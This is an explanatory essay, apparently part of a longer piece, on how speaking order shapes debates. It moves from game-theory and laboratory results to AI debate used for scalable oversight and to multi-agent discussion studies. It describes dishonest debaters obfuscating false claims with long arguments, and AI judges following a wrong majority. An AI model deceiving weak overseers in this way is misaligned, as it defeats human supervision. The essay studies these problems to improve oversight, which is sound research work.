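Now suppose they can reopen the debate before the second vote. If both stay silent at first, 38% beats 18%, leaving a choice between 38% and 25%. Libby will then make the argument, because at worst she gets the 25% she would have got anyway. Rich expects this. If the voters are going to hear the argument, he wants them to hear it while 18% is still available, so he makes it before the first vote. The second debate then adds nothing, but Rich spoke because it was possible.

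Hafer and Landa find that if an assembly can reopen debate before every vote, there is always an equilibrium in which every argument that could affect the result comes out before the first vote. This holds for any order of speaking or voting. The opportunity to reopen debate matters even if nobody uses it, as in Wu's trial.

Allowing debate before only some votes doesn't guarantee that voters will hear from both speakers. For example, if the two extreme options come last on the agenda with no debate between them, both speakers may stay silent to protect a moderate option, so the order of the votes affects what voters hear. In the House of Commons, members often debate a group of amendments together and then vote on them one after another, which is closer to a single debate.

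The theorem shows that a fully informative equilibrium exists, but there may be other equilibria. The 2015 text is also a draft, and one of its examples wrongly treats a voter whose ideal policy is 1/3 as closer to 1/2 than to 1/4. The formal proof that a single debate can fail uses similar numbers. That conclusion still holds because of a simpler example in the draft, which has options at 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 and only one possible argument. Both speakers in that example prefer a certain 1/2 to a gamble between the other two options.

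### When the chance to reply keeps people quiet

A right of reply can also discourage the first speaker. In *Rules of Debate*, Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008) tested this in a laboratory with 165 participants, mostly students. In each round, two speakers tried to influence a listener, who chose a number from 0 to 10. One speaker wanted 0 and the other 10. The listener's own best number was equally likely to be 0 or 10, but nobody knew which. Each person earned 100 tokens minus the squared distance between the chosen number and their own best number.

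A speaker could argue for his number or send an empty message. If he argued for the listener's best number, she learned what it was. Otherwise, she learned only that an argument had failed to persuade her. In one version of the game, she didn't know which speaker had made the failed argument, so she learned nothing from it about her best number.

If both speakers stayed silent, the listener's best choice was 5, which gave everyone 75 tokens. If they had to speak simultaneously in this version, a speaker could expect the following average earnings:

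| | Other speaker silent | Other speaker makes his argument |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 75 | 37.5 |
| He makes his argument | 87.5 | 50 |

Each speaker does better by making his argument, whatever the other does, so both should speak, even though both would earn more if neither spoke. The listener benefits because she always learns which number is best for her.

In the other procedure, the speakers took turns until both passed in a row. If the first argument failed, the second speaker could reply with his own, and the listener would choose the number that the first speaker liked least. Speaking first was therefore worth an average of 50 tokens instead of 87.5, so both speakers should have stayed silent and kept their 75.

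The results were in the predicted direction. In simultaneous debates, speakers made their arguments 67% of the time. When they took turns, first speakers did so at their first opportunity only 35% of the time. That rate fell from 51% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. First speakers had good reason to hold back, because the second speaker answered an unsuccessful opening argument in 54 of 60 cases.

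The listener learned less when the speakers could answer each other. In the last five rounds, she received enough information to identify her best number in 42.5% of debates where speakers took turns, compared with 66% of simultaneous debates. Speakers in simultaneous debates still spoke less often than the theory predicted, apparently in part because some wanted everyone to earn the same 75 tokens.

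In a second version of the game, the listener knew who had made each argument. If an argument for 0 failed, she could infer that her best number was 10. This made speaking risky even if nobody replied, and speakers made their arguments about 33% of the time under both procedures. In *Learning from Debate* (2015), Dickson, Hafer and Landa likewise conclude that the debate rules affect speakers' willingness to argue only when listeners can't learn from unpersuasive arguments.

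The experiment is consistent with the result about reopening debate before each vote. In the laboratory, silence led the listener to compromise on 5, which both speakers preferred to a gamble between 0 and 10. In the tax example, silence couldn't protect the compromise, because the first vote would remove 18% and leave Libby with nothing to lose by speaking. If there are only two options from the start, such as guilty and not guilty, the side that is behind already has nothing to lose. Hafer and Landa find that every argument that could change the result is then made, whatever the order of speaking.

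## How does speaking order affect debates between AI models?

AI researchers use debate to check answers that a person may be unable to check alone. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. The method relies on false answers being harder to defend than to refute. It is one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

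Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI models in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The debaters state their answers and then take turns making short statements. To check that a chess move wins, a judge would normally have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. In a debate, the judge follows only one line of play, because each debater picks the strongest reply to the other's last statement. In theory, more turns therefore let the judge settle harder questions. In a small experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the judge identified 88.9% of the digits, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random.

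In two experiments from 2024, the debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, having read only the speeches from earlier rounds. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no information that was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

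### Why many debates use simultaneous turns

Suppose each debater makes three speeches. If they take turns, the second debater has the last word and can answer all three of the first debater's speeches, while the first can answer only two of the second's. If they write simultaneously, each can answer only the other's first two speeches.

Even when two AI debaters write their speeches simultaneously, the judge has to read one before the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite earlier research showing that AI judges can favour an answer because of its position. In simultaneous debates, experimenters can cancel this effect by showing the judge the same debate twice, swapping the two speeches in each round the second time, and averaging the results. Suppose a debater would win 60% of the time before an unbiased judge, but the actual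 judge adds ten percentage points to the chances of whoever it reads last. The debater wins 70% of the time when read last and 50% when read first, which averages to 60%.

Swapping the order of sequential speeches doesn't work, because the second speech answers the first and would make no sense before it. The experimenters can hold another debate in which the other model opens, but both models will then write different speeches.

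Even when speeches are simultaneous, having the judge read them in both orders can't make a bad judge useful. A judge that always chose the speech it read last would favour nobody on average, but every debate would end in a tie.

### Does the second debater win more often?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran both formats. They used 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with no agreed right answer. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each debater made three speeches of about 200 words.

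Each of the six pairings of four models held 290 sequential debates, with each model opening once on every question. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and would win 160 or more only about 4% of the time. The second debater won far more often than expected in five of the six pairings. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where GPT-o3 won 76% of the debates. The gap in ability may explain this, because if one model usually wins whether it opens or replies, each position wins about half the time.

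The last word may not explain all of this advantage, because the first debater also chose which side to defend. Carro and colleagues first described the judge to this debater as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view. Models often then chose to defend the view they expected the judge to hold. But the actual judge had no such character and was told to be objective.

In the scientist example, suppose both models think the scientist should stop, but each is told that the judge admires military power. Whichever model opens will choose to defend continuing, leaving the other to argue for stopping. If the real judge also thinks the scientist should stop, the second debater may win both debates because it has the easier side. Letting each model open once gives both models a turn with the easier side, but that side still goes to the second debater each time.

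The models in the experiment were more persuasive when they argued for what they had believed beforehand, which the opening debater often didn't do. The judge also chose the same side of a question in an average of 86% of the sequential debates on it, so the side a model defended mattered a great deal. The experiment's results give good reason to be wary of sequential debate, but they don't show how much the extra reply or the last word helps a debater. To measure this, the experimenters would have to assign the sides and have each model defend both of them from both speaking positions.

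The format also affected how the models compared with one another. The ratings that Carro and colleagues calculated imply that GPT-4o would beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% of the time with simultaneous speeches but only 49% with sequential ones. GPT-o3 was well ahead in both formats.

### Human and AI judges in simultaneous debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided sequential debate because of the earlier result. Their study shows how judges perform when the debaters write simultaneously and the experimenters swap the speeches. It doesn't independently confirm that the second debater has an advantage, because it has no sequential version and shares a lead author with the earlier study.

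Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as past US policy on supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three speeches of up to 100 words each. Five experiments with people had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges heard from a *consultant*, a single model that argued for one of the two statements and answered the judges' questions.

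These are the results for individual judges. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
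| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these debates, only the improvements for people and GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant. People improved a lot, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so they still made many mistakes. More confident people were right more often. In a larger sample that also included people who went on to discuss the debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

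Most of the larger AI judges already did well without a debate, so a debate could help them less. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs to start with, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Swapping the order of the speeches kept it from favouring one side, but not every judge used the arguments well.

### What further replies add

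Elasky and colleagues tested whether a judge needs a full exchange or only one criticism. One model, the *proposer*, answers a question. A second model, the *critic*, reads the answer and writes a response agreeing or disagreeing with it. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. In the full exchange, the proposer and critic also write two rounds of speeches, both writing simultaneously in each round.

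The questions were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Computers can check the answers to both, so the experimenters knew when the judge was right. The judge saw the whole problem, and the critic was not required to disagree. The experimenters compared this setup with one in which a proposer defended its answer without a critic.

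Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 70 of 100 answers were correct, a judge that approved everything would be right 70% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only about 41%. The full debates changed the scores as follows:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change in macro-F1 |
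|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In the three pairings with large gains, judges did about as well when they saw only the critic's opening as when they saw the full exchange. The two versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. In the other two pairings, neither version helped.

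The critic has read the proposer's answer, so its opening is already a reply. The result suggests that one reply was enough and further replies added little, not that replies are useless. Similarly, one refutation settles Glazer and Rubinstein's television debate when the opponent can find the flaw. The experiment doesn't test the value of the last word, because the later speeches were simultaneous.

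The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when a critic also spoke. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, so a longer exchange would give it more to summarise.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The gain for the largest Qwen pairing also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the experimenters gave the judge simpler instructions. They tested finished models and did not use the debates to train them. Further replies might be more useful in training, where a model could learn to avoid claims it would later have to defend.

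### A debate built around asymmetric turns

In the debates described so far, the two sides could in principle have swapped roles. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) presents a debate in which the roles differ and the order of moves is essential.

A dishonest debater can win with a long argument even when the opponent knows that the argument as a whole fails. Suppose the debater supports a false claim with ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. If the opponent has to name the faulty step, it has only a one in ten chance of guessing correctly.

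In prover-estimator debate, one model, the *prover*, defends a claim, and the other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities. Each round has three moves:

1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of them and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.

The debate then moves to the chosen claim. The process repeats until a claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

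In the ten-step example, the estimator can express doubt about the whole argument without finding the mistake, by saying that each step is 90% likely to be correct. The prover must then challenge one of these figures. But if it doesn't know where the mistake is either, any step it picks has a 90% chance of being correct, so it can't expect to gain by calling the figure too low.

The same rules restrain a dishonest estimator. If all ten steps are correct, the estimator can make the argument look weak only by giving at least one step too low a probability. An honest prover can pick that step and challenge its probability.

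The estimator therefore has to commit to all ten figures before the prover picks one. If the prover picked first, the estimator could give an honest figure for that step and put its false doubts on the other nine. The prover also has to set out its steps before the estimator gives its figures, or it could rewrite its argument to fit them.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent, but only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities assigned to its steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 correct steps and a dishonest estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are correct appears to be only 37%. But each figure is just 0.1 percentage points too low, so the prover has little to gain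 by challenging any one of them.

This mathematical result shows what well-trained debaters could achieve under these rules, but not whether training would produce debaters that play this way.

### When the models discuss and vote

In many other systems, several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote, with no outside judge. Researchers often call this *multi-agent debate*, although the models need not take opposite sides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of such systems and concludes that researchers have settled on a narrow range of designs by convention, without systematically comparing the alternatives.

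In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) tested the effect of speaking order in groups of three models, made up of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The models spoke in turn for four rounds, each seeing everything said so far, and the majority answer in the final round became the group's answer. The experiment used ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions in science, mathematics and other subjects.

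They compared groups where the stronger model spoke before the other two with groups where it spoke after them. To measure its influence, they looked at questions where the models gave different answers when working alone and the group then chose one of those answers:

| Position of the stronger model | Group chose the stronger model's answer | Group was correct |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79.8% | 68.8% |
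| Last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking order had a large effect on which model prevailed and a smaller effect on accuracy. Both groups did better than the stronger model alone, which was right 62.3% of the time. The weaker model alone was right 41.3% of the time. In a vote without discussion, the two copies of the weaker model would normally have outvoted the stronger model whenever it disagreed, so the discussion helped even when the stronger model spoke last.

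Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but their comparison also changes how many opponents have already spoken when the stronger model first speaks. If it speaks last, it may already have read two messages supporting the same wrong answer. If it speaks first, it can persuade the next speaker before the two copies of the weaker model form a majority. Putting the stronger model in the middle would help separate the effect of going first from the effect of being outnumbered.

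Instructions can offset some of the disadvantage of speaking last. When the experimenters told the stronger model to be less agreeable in that position, its influence rose by 9.6 percentage points and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, about 70% of the accuracy lost by putting it last. Telling the weaker models to be more agreeable as well gave the stronger model still more influence but made the group less accurate, probably because their objections were sometimes useful.

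### Some models follow and others don't

The effect of order depends on which models are debating. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. The models answered either simultaneously or in turn, for up to four rounds, and stopped when they agreed.

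GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed immediately on 66% of the disputes when they answered independently. The rate rose to nearly 90% when GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, but fell to about 40% when Claude answered after reading GPT-4.1's.

In simultaneous discussions, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict once it had given one, although it was the most easily influenced of the three models in the other format. It changed its verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in between 28% and 41%.

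Sachdeva and van Nuenen use a statistical model to estimate how much a verdict already given in the same round affects the next speaker. Suppose a model would otherwise have an even chance of choosing a particular verdict. If one earlier speaker has just chosen it, their estimates imply these chances:

| Next speaker | Chance of giving the same verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% |
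| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% |

If two earlier speakers have both chosen it, GPT-4.1's chance rises to about 99%. A group of models like this can agree almost immediately on whatever the first one says, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's committees, while a group like DeepSeek-V3.2 would be more likely to split. These disputes have no verified answers, so the experiment can't show which format leads to better judgments. The experimenters also ran each discussion only once, and newer models may behave differently.

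Letting models see one another's answers within the same round doesn't always have a clear effect on the group. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) compared two formats in which three small models forecast how world events would affect inflation. Each model saw the others' earlier responses from the same round in one format, and only their responses from the previous round in the other. Across 100 matched discussions, the formats did not differ significantly in how far the forecasts converged, how varied the arguments were or how often the models referred to one another.

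Zargari Marandi shuffled the speaking order in both formats, so any advantage it gave a particular model would have tended to average out. The experiment didn't measure accuracy. Forecasts converged significantly more in a third format, where a judge ranked the models and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. But leaving out a model can reduce disagreement even if the remaining models don't change their forecasts.

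Models can still copy one another when they discuss something simultaneously. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of AI judges read a debate and then discussed it. The judges wrote their comments simultaneously, but each then had to read the others' comments in some order. The experimenters listed the comments from first judge to last in the first round and reversed the list in the second, so every judge had the same average position.

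In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven different judges that mixed several models. Controlling the order of comments can remove one source of bias, but judges who think alike may still follow the majority when it is wrong.

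### Why the advantage can change sides

In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the second speaker usually had the advantage, while in Xu and colleagues' discussions, going first was better. These results are compatible because the models respond to an earlier speech in different ways.

A debater before a judge can't change sides. Models in the 2025 experiment were instructed not to concede, so the second debater used what it had read to attack the first. The judge took no part in the exchange and decided only after reading this attack, which the first debater had no chance to answer.

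In a discussion, the models that read the first answer also vote on the result, and they can adopt that answer themselves. Suppose one model would answer A on its own and another would answer B. If they debate before a judge, the second model finds a weakness in A and argues for B. If they discuss the question instead, the second model may read the case for A and switch to A without ever raising the objection.

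GPT-4.1 readily adopted another model's verdict before giving its own, but rarely changed its verdict afterwards. This suggests why speaking order matters, since only the first speaker can present its answer to all the other models before they have given theirs.

A model may still give extra weight to the last thing it reads, as many human listeners do. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others (2026) in which models wrote their views independently and the experimenters changed only where each view appeared in the text. Views that appeared later had more influence. In a real discussion, the order can also change what the models write, and the first speaker's influence on what the others write may outweigh the advantage of being read last.

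Adding an outside judge might not solve the problem if the debaters can still change sides. If the second model adopts the first one's mistake, the judge hears the same wrong answer twice and no argument against it.
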